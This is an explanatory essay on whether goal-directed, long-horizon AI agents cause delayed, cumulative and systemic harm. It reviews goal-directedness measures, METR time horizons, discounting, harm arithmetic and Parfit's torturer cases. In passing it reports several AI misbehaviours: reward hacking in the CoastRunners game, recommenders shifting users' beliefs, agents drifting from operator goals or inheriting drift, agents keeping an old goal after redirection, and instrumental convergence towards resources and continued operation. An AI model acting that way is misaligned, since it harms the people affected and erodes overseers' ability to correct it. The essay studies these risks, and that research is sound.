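# Goal-directedness and long-horizon planning as sources of compounding and systemic harm from AI

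## The claim and the systems it concerns

An AI agent is a software system that acts to bring about a goal, whereas an ordinary chatbot only produces text for a person. Companies now sell agents that write and run code, operate a web browser or handle office tasks. These agents differ in how consistently their behaviour serves one goal and in how far ahead they plan. Some researchers claim that agents that are highly goal-directed and plan far ahead cause a distinctive kind of harm, which appears late, builds up from steps that look harmless individually, and reaches people who never chose to use the system.

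*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) presents a version of this claim to researchers in Fairness, Accountability, Transparency and Ethics (FATE), a field that has documented the damage algorithms do in areas such as health care, finance and policing. The paper has 22 authors, most at the University of Cambridge or Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal, and appeared in June 2023 at FAccT, a conference for the field. FATE researchers had mostly studied systems already in wide use, and Chan and colleagues asked them to look ahead to systems that companies were only starting to deploy.

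### Agents, rewards and objectives

The word "agent" has no accepted definition. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) say so in *The AI Agent Index*, a public database of deployed agents. In the next edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) decline to choose among the proposed definitions.

Reinforcement learning, a way of training a system by trial and error, gives the simplest picture of an agent. In Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, which Chan and colleagues quote, the agent is what learns and decides, and the environment is everything outside it. The agent picks an action, the environment changes in response, and the agent receives a number called the reward. Training then adjusts the system so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. Much of the worry about long-term planning starts with the fact that the goal is to maximise reward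 over time, so a move that earns nothing now can still be the right one if it makes a larger reward possible later.

An objective is the outcome that a system is supposed to bring about, or the outcome that its behaviour in fact serves. A reward is a number that somebody chose in the hope of capturing that outcome, and it can fail to do so. Chan and colleagues retell the case of CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which programmers wanted a system to finish the race but trained it to maximise its score. The system learned to leave the track and turn in circles forever, which earned a high score. Its behaviour was goal-directed, but the goal was not the one the programmers intended. Even a system that learned from a correctly specified objective may do something completely different in a new environment after training.

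Most agents on sale today are built on a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, usually text. Developers add software, which Casper and colleagues call scaffolding, that lets the model store information, plan a series of steps and use tools such as a search engine. The goal is given as a written instruction, so nobody has to write a reward for the particular task, though developers also use reinforcement learning to train the underlying models.

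The 2025 index used a fairly low threshold for calling a system an agent. A system had to take a high-level instruction and reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, work through most of a task independently, change things on a computer and handle vague instructions. Staufer and colleagues found 30 products that met these criteria and others for reach and availability. Three tool calls in a row hardly amount to long-horizon planning, so a product can count as an agent without being the sort of system the claim concerns.

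### Agency as a matter of degree

Chan and colleagues get around the quarrel over definitions by refusing to sort systems into agents and non-agents. Philosophers, psychologists, sociologists and computer scientists all use the word differently, and any yes-or-no test would have to side with some of them against the rest. The paper lists four characteristics instead. The more of them a system has, particularly in combination, the more agency it has:

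- Underspecification is the degree to which the system can accomplish a goal without anyone spelling out how.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a person stepping in between.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular, quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which its design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on one another over time in pursuit of a goal, or to make predictions over a long time horizon.

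Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, clicks through the results, reads the papers, follows up the bibliographies and writes the review. A more agentic system needs only the topic and does the rest. All four characteristics increase together. The user states a topic but no method, no person intervenes between searches, every step serves the finished review, and what the system reads later depends on what it found earlier. Chan and colleagues add that the user would not need to specify which papers are relevant, and might not be able to. The system is more convenient, but the user has less control over the review.

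Usage data show that underspecification is now common. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as done, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. A model classified the decisions by reading transcripts, so the percentages are rough. Still, they suggest that users mostly decide what they want and leave the method to the software.

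The phrase "as if" limits the definition of goal-directedness to behaviour. A system can be highly goal-directed without wanting anything, and Chan and colleagues explicitly set aside consciousness and moral agency. Verbs such as "pursue" and "choose" are shorthand for computational processes, as Staufer and colleagues note.

Agency in this sense also differs from autonomy, the ability to run for a long time without a human operator. Many factory robots are highly autonomous, but Chan and colleagues do not count them as agentic because they stay inside the factory and their actions affect only the product they are making.

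Some scholars object that AI agency is a myth that hides the people who build AI systems and the often exploited workers whose labour those systems depend on. Chan and colleagues share this concern but defend talk of AI agency, arguing that people who rule out machine agency in advance will fail to notice when they hand decisions over. They also separate agency from responsibility by analogy with employment. An employer who hires negligently can be liable for the harm an employee does, even though the employee has agency. I think this answers the charge that talk of AI agency must excuse developers, but companies may still use it as an excuse.

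The claim is about goal-directedness and long-term planning. The other two characteristics complicate any test of it. An agent with write access to a company's database may do damage because no person checks its actions, and a short-sighted agent with the same access might do just as much. A harmful incident involving an agent supports the claim only if the pursuit of a goal over time contributed to the harm.

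### Harm that arrives late and spreads

Chan and colleagues define a systemic harm as one that is "pervasively embedded in society", and a delayed harm as one "whose cause has a non-immediate impact". They treat the two together because harms that are both systemic and delayed are hard to analyse, because they affect a diffuse group of people and their causes occurred some time earlier.

The paper's most important point is that a system making only low-stakes decisions can still do serious damage that is long-lasting and hard to fix, because actions that seem inconsequential one by one can be destructive together. Its example is rent-setting software, which may have contributed significantly to higher housing costs across the United States. Regulators and companies, however, tend to look hardest at high-stakes decisions, such as a diagnosis or a prison sentence.

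The paper's other main example, social media, is weaker support for the claim. Chan and colleagues mention mental health problems, political polarisation and fake news, but concede that the evidence on many of these is mixed and that many of the harms do not involve algorithms trained to act over long time horizons. Systems with quite short time horizons can evidently cause delayed, widespread harm, so such harm alone does not show that planning makes things worse. Chan and colleagues are also concerned about recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning, which have an incentive to change users' preferences or beliefs if that raises the measured reward. YouTube and Facebook had already deployed such systems when the paper came out.

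### Five claims in one

The general claim bundles together several statements that can be true or false separately. On the full version, AI systems that pursue goals persistently and plan far ahead tend to do five things:

- They cause delayed harm, which appears well after the action that caused it.
- They cause cumulative harm, which is the sum of many contributions, each small or unnoticeable alone.
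- They cause systemic harm, which spreads through a market, institution or society, or becomes part of how it works, and does not stop at the parties to one action.
- They acquire resources, such as money, computing power or influence over others.
- They shape their environment, changing the people, rules or conditions around them in ways that make their objective easier to reach.

The statements about delay, accumulation and spread describe harm, while those about resources and the environment describe behaviour that may or may not hurt anyone. An agent that rents extra computing power to finish a job on time has acquired a resource, and its owner may welcome this. A recommender system could shift the tastes of millions of users without acquiring anything. A single bad decision about a pension fund could cause harm that appears decades later, without any accumulation of small steps. Each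 statement therefore needs its own evidence, and a test in which an agent acquires resources is not evidence of slow damage to a housing market.

Each statement is also comparative. Human organisations and simple software also cause delayed and systemic harm, so the claim is informative only if more goal-directedness or a longer planning horizon (how far ahead a system considers consequences when it chooses an action) makes such harm more likely or more severe.

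In the sociotechnical argument for the claim, harm arises from agentic systems together with incentives and the institutions and people that deploy and depend on these systems. For example, separate groups might each delegate a little more to such systems, and everyone gradually loses power. In the instrumental-convergence argument, many different agents will have reason to seek some of the same means, such as resources and continued operation, because these serve almost any final goal.

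### How long agents now run

In 2023 this claim was largely about future systems. Chan and colleagues listed acting capably over long time horizons as an unsolved technical problem, and said they were not predicting significantly more agentic systems soon. Since then, agents have begun to work on a single goal for days.

The best-documented case comes from mathematics. In August 2026, a small team at Anthropic set Claude to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing out the proof in Lean, a language that a computer can check line by line. Claude finished after eleven days of largely autonomous work. According to Anthropic, the proof runs to 13 million lines and rests on about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a human effort to formalise the theorem, acknowledged the complete proof in a blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026).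 Lean can confirm the mathematics, but the only evidence for the running time and the degree of autonomy is Anthropic's own account.

Dozens of agents worked in parallel over those eleven days, and none ran continuously throughout. People occasionally told them what to prioritise but wrote no mathematics. Much of the persistence came from the software around the model. Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The effort succeeded after Anthropic moved it to a platform that mapped which theorems depended on which, and the agents used that map to decide what to prove next.

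Commercial users also report long runs. In Digiday's *At S4 Capital’s Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days*, an executive at the advertising firm Monks describes coding agents that worked for 36 to 48 hours without making mistakes. His account of his own firm's work deserves less weight than a proof anyone can check.

Everyday runs are usually much shorter. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works between one user instruction and the next in interactive sessions. The median was around 45 seconds, according to the passage of the study that Latent Space, an AI newsletter, reproduces. The 99.9th percentile was just over 45 minutes in January 2026, up from under 25 minutes the previous autumn. Runs of several days were therefore very rare with these tools, at least in interactive sessions at the start of the year.

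The same passage warns against confusing these durations with the hours that METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, reports for its benchmark tasks. METR's figure, about five hours for the model in question, is a task length, meaning the time a skilled person would need for the work. The model may finish much sooner. Neither task length nor operating period measures the planning horizon, and an agent could work for eleven days while planning only one theorem ahead.

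## Goal-directedness and planning horizon

Chan and colleagues define goal-directedness as the degree to which a system acts as if it were built to achieve a particular objective. Their definition doesn't specify how to measure that degree, and researchers have proposed measures that can give different results for the same system. None of these measures shows how far ahead a system plans.

### Goals as predictions

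The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave an influential account of when to attribute goals to something. An observer takes what he called the intentional stance by treating a thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will do whatever serves those desires. If these predictions are reliable, the observer is justified in attributing goals to the thing, whatever its internal workings. For example, someone playing against a chess program can expect it to protect its queen without having read its code.

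MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). The researcher picks a candidate goal and writes it as a utility function, a rule that assigns a value to each outcome. For every level of success at that goal, the method then constructs the most random behaviour that would reach it, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and a level of competence. MEG is the accuracy of the best of these predictions minus the accuracy of a random guess:

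MEG = average of [ln(probability that the best prediction gave to the chosen action) − ln(1/number of available actions)], added up over all decisions

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and runs towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives "towards the cheese" a probability of 80%, and its average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. A coin-flip prediction averages ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, and one that runs at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's position.

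MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on a small simulated grid where an agent has to reach a goal square while wind pushes it towards a cliff. An agent that took a random action 10% of the time had a MEG of 2.4 for the goal that the designers had set, and one that did so half the time had 0.20. The scores were much higher, 26.1 and 2.9, when an algorithm could search for whichever goal best fitted the behaviour. Making the task easier also lowered the score. When the designers widened the goal from one square to three, the MEG of an agent that played perfectly fell from 37.8 to 16.8, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that anything is aiming at it. (At four squares it rose slightly, to 18.9.)

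MEG measures how much evidence a system's choices give of a goal, so the result depends on which goal the researcher tests for. Any system with fixed behaviour looks perfectly goal-directed if its goal is assumed to be doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that computing a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes would be uninformative. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or by searching for goals inside a model.

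This objection seems right about absolute scores, but it is weaker against comparisons. Researchers who agree on the outcome and the environment can compare two systems on the same scale. In questions about harm, the outcome is often obvious, such as the level of rents or the opinions of users.

A harder problem is that the score covers only situations in which someone observed the system. Two different goals can produce the same behaviour in those situations and different behaviour in others. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore combines behavioural tests with an examination of models' internal representations, on the grounds that a system with a bad objective may behave well because doing so serves that objective.

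### Using the abilities a system has

MEG also mixes goal-directedness with skill, since a clumsy system's mistakes look like randomness. Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind, who helped to devise MEG, later worked on a measure that tries to remove the effect of skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". Their score is a fraction:

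GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of abilities − random performance)

In a made-up example, a model has to build a tall tower. Random building would give 15 cm, full use of the model's abilities would give 18 cm, and the model reaches 17 cm, so its score is 2/3. A model with poor abilities that makes full use of them scores 1.

It is difficult to find out what a model would achieve if it fully used its abilities. Everitt and colleagues estimate this by testing each ability separately in a simulated world of toy blocks. In one task, the model must stack the two tallest blocks, but each measurement is typically off by 10%, so a careful builder measures each block several times. The researchers first ask the model only to estimate the height of a single block and record its errors. They then simulate 10,000 builders that make similar errors and always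 stack the two blocks that seem tallest. If the model builds lower towers than the simulated builders, it has not fully used its abilities. Other tasks are to split the blocks into two towers of similar height, and to build those towers while the environment interferes with some actions and inserts Wikipedia passages as distractions.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in spring 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness, meaning full use of their abilities toward the goal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and started building anyway. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified arrangement but no better than other models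 when it also had to work out the arrangement. The ranking of models stayed roughly the same across tasks, which is some evidence that the goal-directedness score reflects a stable property of each model.

Worse performance in longer conversations doesn't fully explain why the Gemini models fell short of their abilities. When Everitt and colleagues led the models through the subtasks one at a time in a single long conversation, they generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but its performance stayed well below what its abilities allowed.

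A low score does not show that a model lacks goals, because developers may also have trained it to keep its answers short and finish promptly, both of which conflict with careful measuring. The eight models are several generations old, so the method is of more lasting interest than the scores.

### Goal strength and goal persistence

MEG and the block-building score mainly measure goal strength, meaning how far a system's choices serve a goal compared with chance or with what its abilities allow. Goal persistence is how long the system keeps serving the goal as setbacks and distractions accumulate. Everitt and colleagues ran a small test of persistence in which a tower of 15 blocks falls down partway through and the model can rebuild it or give up. Models with higher scores on the main tasks mostly rebuilt more, though the Gemini models were exceptions.

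Newer agents can do each step well and still stop too soon. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, to collect a set number of valid items from code repositories, and a separate program checked the count. The agents completed many of the tasks that required 50 items, but at 100 items they succeeded in only three of nine attempts per condition. Nine attempts is a small sample, but the 100-item tasks differ from the 50-item tasks in little besides length.

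An agent can also keep working while the goal it serves changes. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) calls this goal drift and measures it in a simulated investment firm. A language model manages the portfolio, and its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) sets a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each step is one trading quarter. The stocks fall into two groups, so investing to lower emissions leaves less money to invest for maximum profit. Emails from unhappy clients and news about successful competitors then push the agent towards the other goal without ordering it to switch.

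The drift score is the drop in the share of the budget that goes into the right stocks when the agent is under this pressure. A drop from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2, and the maximum is 1. Arike and colleagues ran each test 20 times with different random draws on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the prompt only stated the goal, scores after 30 quarters ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. Drift almost disappeared when the prompt added that this was the agent's "one and only goal".

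A stronger prompt was not enough to prevent drift in another version of the experiment, in which the agent first pursued profit as a means to its real goal of cutting emissions and then had to notice when to switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after just 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some of which had a profit phase of 64 quarters. Agents drifted more by failing to sell old stocks than by buying the wrong ones.

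Arike and colleagues also tested possible causes of the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with filler text of the same length, most of the drift went away, so distance from the original instruction explains little of it. When they replaced the agent's own earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the length of the phase. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their past behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. Some of the measured drift may come from the agent following its training rather than from a fading goal, because the emails worked best when they appealed to helpfulness or harmlessness, which developers train into models.

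Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading test with newer models, a stronger prompt and a score that lets an agent recover. All the newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed practically no drift over 30 quarters of pressure. The researchers then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. An agent that resists pressure when it starts afresh may still pick up a wrong goal from another agent's records.

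Agents can also be too persistent. When Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt after 15 quarters, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old one. Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist drift may lack corrigibility, the ability to be corrected or redirected by people. In a second simulation, agents had to prioritize insured emergency-room patients while the hospital's administration urged them to prioritize by severity. Agents counted as drifting if they treated the sickest patients first, which most people would prefer.

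A drift score thus measures departure from an instruction but does not show whether the departure is bad. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that testers still have no accepted way to tell drift from sensible adaptation, such as changing priorities when new intelligence arrives.

### The discount factor and the effective horizon

In reinforcement learning, designers influence a system's planning horizon through the discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. A reward t steps in the future counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward now, and training aims to maximise the discounted total:

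G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

If the reward is 1 at every step forever, the discounted total is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is called the effective horizon. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99, so the endless stream of rewards has the same total as 10 or 100 undiscounted rewards.

Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count, but they count for less the further away they are. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its value, and a reward 100 steps away counts for less than 0.003%. At γ = 0.99, the reward 100 steps away counts for about 37%. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 in 50 steps. The later reward is worth about 0.01 at γ = 0.9 and about 1.21 at γ = 0.99, so only the agent with the higher discount factor should wait. The same arithmetic affects whether an agent benefits from working now to change its environment.

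A step can last any length of time. A hundred steps take 25 years if each is a trading quarter, and one second if a controller makes 100 decisions per second.

The discount factor γ is less informative about how far ahead an agent plans when the agent is built on a language model. γ is part of the training objective, and the trained model may not necessarily weigh future consequences in the same way. A written instruction such as "keep this customer for ten years" also gives the agent a timescale that no training setting specifies.

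Measures of goal-directedness alone do not show how far ahead an agent's goal extends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that an agent that is goal-directed with respect to next week must be at least as goal-directed with respect to tomorrow, provided that its actions can affect next week only through the state of things tomorrow. Researchers can therefore find signs of a distant goal by looking at near outcomes, but an agent whose goal concerns only tomorrow could leave the same signs. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to change the distant consequences, keep the near ones fixed and see whether the agent chooses differently.

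### Task length and METR's time horizon

Researchers also use "horizon" for the length of a task, which causes confusion. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions it requires. It separates this from context length, how much text a model can process at once, and from long-term memory, whether information remains available in later steps or sessions. A model with a short context can work through a task with thousands of steps if the surrounding software keeps summarising what has happened. Task horizon, context length and long-term memory all differ from planning horizon.

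METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes half the time. It estimates this by timing people on a set of tasks and running the model on the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the result is best read as a lower bound of about 16 hours. Because success falls as tasks get longer, the tasks a model can complete dependably are shorter than its time horizon.

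None of this shows that the model plans 16 hours ahead. It could finish a 16-hour programming task by repeatedly running the tests and fixing whichever one fails, looking only one step ahead each time. Or the surrounding software may hold the plan. Chen and colleagues report that the same model completes longer tasks when developers improve that software. Conversely, an analyst might take an hour to choose an investment for a pension fund but have to think about the next 40 years. METR's figure is still relevant because some long tasks probably require planning, but it doesn't distinguish good planning from reacting well many times in a row.

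### Six test cases

The table applies these definitions to six systems and adds the operating period, which is how long a system runs. The entries are judgements about typical examples, and nobody has measured them all on one scale.

| System | Goal-directedness | Planning horizon | Task length | Operating period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | High, towards one temperature | None; it reacts to the current reading | One switch on or off | Years |
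| Factory robot that repeats a fixed movement | High in its usual setting, low outside it | None; an engineer planned the movement | Seconds or minutes per part | Years |
| Chess engine | High, towards winning | Many moves, but never past the end of the game | One game | Minutes or hours |
| Credit-scoring model | Low; the lender acts on the score | None, although the forecast covers years | One score | Years |
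| Agent restarted daily without memory | Can be high | Can be long | Usually a day's work at most | One day per run |
| The same agent with a memory file | Can be high, but the file can pass on drift | Can be long, and plans can count on later runs | Weeks or more | Months, as a chain of runs |

A high goal-directedness score implies little on its own. A thermostat would get the top score of 0.69 per decision on maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), like the mouse that always finds the cheese, because the goal "keep the room at 20 degrees" predicts every switch it makes. The simple rule "switch on below 20 degrees" predicts its behaviour equally well, but MEG compares the goal only with random guessing.

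The robot would also score well as long as every part arrives in the right place. If a part arrives five centimetres to the left, the robot still welds where the part should have been, and the goal no longer predicts what it does.

The credit-scoring model is a difficult case for Chan and colleagues' definitions. Developers trained it to achieve a quantifiable objective, accurate prediction, and the definition of long-term planning includes making predictions over a long time horizon. By these definitions, the model has a fair amount of both goal-directedness and long-term planning. But it doesn't choose actions based on what will happen to the borrower, and any planning years ahead is done by the lender.

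The last two rows separate memory from planning. An agent that forgets everything overnight can still order stock today for a sale in three months, but it can't follow up unless it can still find yesterday's orders and files. The memory file lets it continue a plan across runs and so take on much longer tasks. It also exposes the agent to the problem that Menon and colleagues found, because a record of yesterday's drift can affect what it does today. Even without the file, an agent that gets the same instruction every morning can keep making changes in the same direction. If told to raise revenue, it might increase a price slightly in every run, and after a year customers would face a large increase that no single run had planned.

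## Delayed, cumulative, compounding and systemic harm

An agent that raises a price slightly in every run causes cumulative harm, which builds up in small steps. This harm may also be delayed, systemic or compounding, but it need not be, because each of the four kinds can occur without the others. Harm is compounding when it makes further harm larger or more likely, and so grows faster than the sum of its causes.

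### Each kind on its own

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gives a case of harm that is only delayed. Someone exposes another person to a dose of radiation, which causes a fatal cancer many years later. One act kills one person, and that death makes no other death more likely. (The tumour itself grows by compounding, so the classification depends on whether one counts deaths or cancer cells.)

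Cumulative harm need not be delayed, systemic or compounding. For example, a hundred software agents might happen to request a page from the same small website in the same second and take the site down for a minute, though any one request would have been harmless. The outage is immediate, affects one site and does not make the next outage more likely.

Harm can compound without being delayed, cumulative or systemic. For example, an agent running a warehouse might switch off the cooling for one battery, which overheats and sets fire to its neighbours, and they set fire to others. The harm compounds as the fire spreads, but it comes from one action, takes minutes and falls on one owner.

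Systemic harm can also come from a single action with an immediate effect. For example, a payment company might install a faulty update that stops every shop in the country from taking cards for an hour. This harms people who have never dealt with the company, but the harm doesn't build up from small contributions or compound over time.

Real cases usually combine several kinds of harm. Chan and colleagues use rent-setting software as an example of systemic, delayed harm. That harm is also cumulative, because it adds up across a very large number of separate rents.

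### Harm that adds up, grows or heals

Suppose an agent causes one unit of harm a week. If the units only add up, the total is a plain sum of contributions:

H = h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ

After a year the total is 52. Compounding follows a different rule, in which existing harm produces more harm:

H(t+1) = (1 + r)H(t) + h

H(t) is the total harm after t weeks, h is the new harm the agent adds each week, and r is the weekly rate at which existing harm grows. Starting from zero with h = 1 and r = 0.05, the total is 1 after the first week, 2.05 after the second and about 3.15 after the third. After 52 weeks it is (1.05⁵² − 1)/0.05, or about 233. The agent directly caused 52 of those units, and the other 181 came from the growth of existing harm.

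The same formula covers harm that fades over time. If r is −0.05, 5% of the existing harm disappears each week, and the total levels off at 20, where weekly recovery equals weekly damage.

| Weeks | Heals by 5% a week | Only adds up | Grows by 5% a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 | 4 | 4.3 |
| 13 | 9.7 | 13 | 17.7 |
| 26 | 14.7 | 26 | 51.1 |
| 52 | 18.6 | 52 | 233 |
| 104 | 19.9 | 104 | 3,177 |

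After a month the three totals are nearly the same, so a short trial would hardly distinguish them. If someone switches the agent off after a year, healing harm fades and additive harm stays at 52, but compounding harm keeps doubling about every 14 weeks for as long as the feedback lasts. Early prevention is worth more when harm compounds, because the unit of harm done in the first week has grown to 12 by the end of the year, while the unit done in the last week is still 1. As a fire uses up its fuel or a rumour reaches most of the people who could hear it, though, growth slows, so no real feedback continues at 5% a week forever.

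Some harm stays invisible until the total passes a threshold T. If V is the visible harm, a simple version is:

V = 0 when H is at most T, and V = H − T when H is above T

With a threshold of 40, visible harm starts in week 41 if the units only add up and in week 23 if they compound. If they heal, it never starts, because the total never exceeds 20. The accumulative hypothesis of existential risk describes a similar threshold, where many smaller disruptions weaken a society until one more triggers a collapse. Thresholds also make compounding harder to recognise. Harm that adds up steadily seems to appear suddenly when it crosses a threshold, just as accelerating harm does, so a sudden appearance is poor evidence of compounding.

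### One flaw in a hundred agents

The formulas above describe the amount of harm over time, whereas systemic harm is about how far harm reaches. A shared cause is a common way for harm to reach many places at once.

Suppose 100 agents each have a 1% chance of failing in any month. If the failures are independent, an average of one agent fails per month, and the chance that ten or more fail in the same month is about 1 in 13 million. Suppose instead that all 100 agents run on the same model, which has a flaw with a 1% chance each month of making them all fail. In 99 months out of 100 nothing happens, and in the remaining month every agent fails. The average is still one failure per month, so if each failure causes the same loss, the expected loss is unchanged.

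But harm often rises faster than the number of failures. If three agents in a hospital stop working, staff and the other 97 can probably cover for them, but nobody can cover for all 100. If harm rises with the square of the number of agents that fail together, it averages about 2 units a month with independent failures and 100 with the shared flaw. Even if only half of each agent's 1% risk comes from the common model, there is still a 1 in 200 chance each month that all the agents fail together.

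Failures add up even when they are independent. With 100 independent agents, the chance that at least one fails in a given month is 63%. Parfit makes a similar point about nuclear reactors. If a component has a one-in-a-million chance each day of causing a catastrophe, operators with many reactors and many such components will soon have run that risk a million times, even though each chance looks negligible. By then the chance of at least one catastrophe is also about 63%, assuming that the components fail independently.

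A flaw shared by many agents can cause systemic harm without compounding, because each agent fails without affecting the others. In contagion, one agent's failure gives the next agent bad data and makes it fail too, so the harm both spreads and compounds. Neither process requires any agent to plan ahead, so if 100 chatbots failed at once, that would mainly be evidence about the danger of relying on one model.

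### Parfit's Harmless Torturers

The examples so far depend on the assumption that small contributions are real harms that can be added up. Parfit asked whether this is true when nobody can notice the difference any one act makes.

Parfit starts with a case called the Bad Old Days. A thousand torturers each have one victim, who already feels mild pain. Each torturer turns a switch on a machine a thousand times. The victim can't notice the effect of any single turn, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. In the next case, the Harmless Torturers, each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer just as much, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

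An AI agent that works on the same customer for years is like a torturer in the Bad Old Days, and thousands of agents that each affect everyone slightly are like the Harmless Torturers. It would be strange if an operator could make the harm disappear by dividing the same work among more agents.

A thousand turns of the switches leave the victim in agony, even though he cannot feel the difference any single turn makes. Someone could object that no single turn makes the pain worse, because pain is something people feel. But if the pain after one turn is no worse than before, the pain after two no worse than after one, and so on up to a thousand, then the pain at the end is no worse than at the start, which is absurd. So either pain can get imperceptibly worse, or "no worse than" does not carry over from each step to the next. Parfit makes this argument about a related case, in which many people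 each give thirsty men a drop of water, and it applies equally to the switches.

Parfit believes pain can get imperceptibly worse. People make small mistakes when they report their experiences, and he thinks someone could mind a pain slightly more without noticing. On this view, each torturer adds a little suffering to each of a thousand victims, which is a large amount in total. But in 1984 he preferred an explanation that does not depend on imperceptible pain. Each torturer acts wrongly because he knowingly belongs to a group whose members together cause great suffering, even if he causes none by himself.

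His reason was another case, the Single Torturer, in which only one torturer comes to work and the victims already have natural pain about as bad as 500 turns of the switch would cause. He presses the button once. Many people think this is not wrong, since nobody will notice and he is not part of a group. If they are right, the effects of one press cannot explain why it is wrong on an ordinary day, because the effects are the same.

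The most serious reply to this appeal to groups came from Parfit (1988) himself, who withdrew the appeal in *What We Together Do*, a draft he described as very rough, and argued that the effects of single acts are enough. He changed the Single Torturer into a torturer's innocent nephew, who is offered the chance to press the button during a holiday visit. The machines are already half primed, and the uncle says that lightning did it. The nephew is acting alone if this is true, but adding to the work of a group if the uncle is lying and his colleagues did it. Parfit concludes that pressing the button is equally wrong in both cases because it does the same to the victims.

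This is a strong argument against making everything depend on group membership. But someone who denies that pain can get worse without the victim noticing can still say that the nephew does nothing wrong in either version. Parfit acknowledges this doubt and leaves it aside in the draft. So the case for calling each press harmful still depends on accepting that pain can worsen unnoticed, while the case for calling the result harmful does not.

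Parfit's draft also distinguishes small effects from no effect. In the water case, the helpers pour their pints into a cart that will carry the water to the men. Each added pint gives every man slightly more to drink until the cart is full, after which another pint only makes a pint overflow. In other situations, each extra act may matter a little less than the one before. Dividing a total harm by the number of contributors therefore does not always give the effect of each one.

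The puzzle about perception does not arise for many of the harms that people fear from AI agents. A tenant who pays two dollars too much has lost two dollars, even if she never notices. Parfit treats small financial losses the same way in his example of fishermen who overfish a lake, each slightly reducing the others' catch. McMahan (2021), in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, also discusses harms that are small but perceptible. The puzzle is more relevant where the harm is in someone's experience, as when a recommender system makes millions of users imperceptibly more anxious. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, raised it about the Chernobyl explosion and the toxic leak at Bhopal, which caused deaths and illnesses and allegedly also had painless, imperceptible but slightly harmful effects on many people.

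### Cumulative effects in environmental assessment

Environmental regulators deal with the same sort of harm, which US rules defined for decades. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of projects they propose. Rules from 1978 defined a cumulative impact as what a project adds to the effects of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, whoever takes them. According to the text quoted by Lewis & Clark Law School, such impacts can come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions taking place over a period of time".

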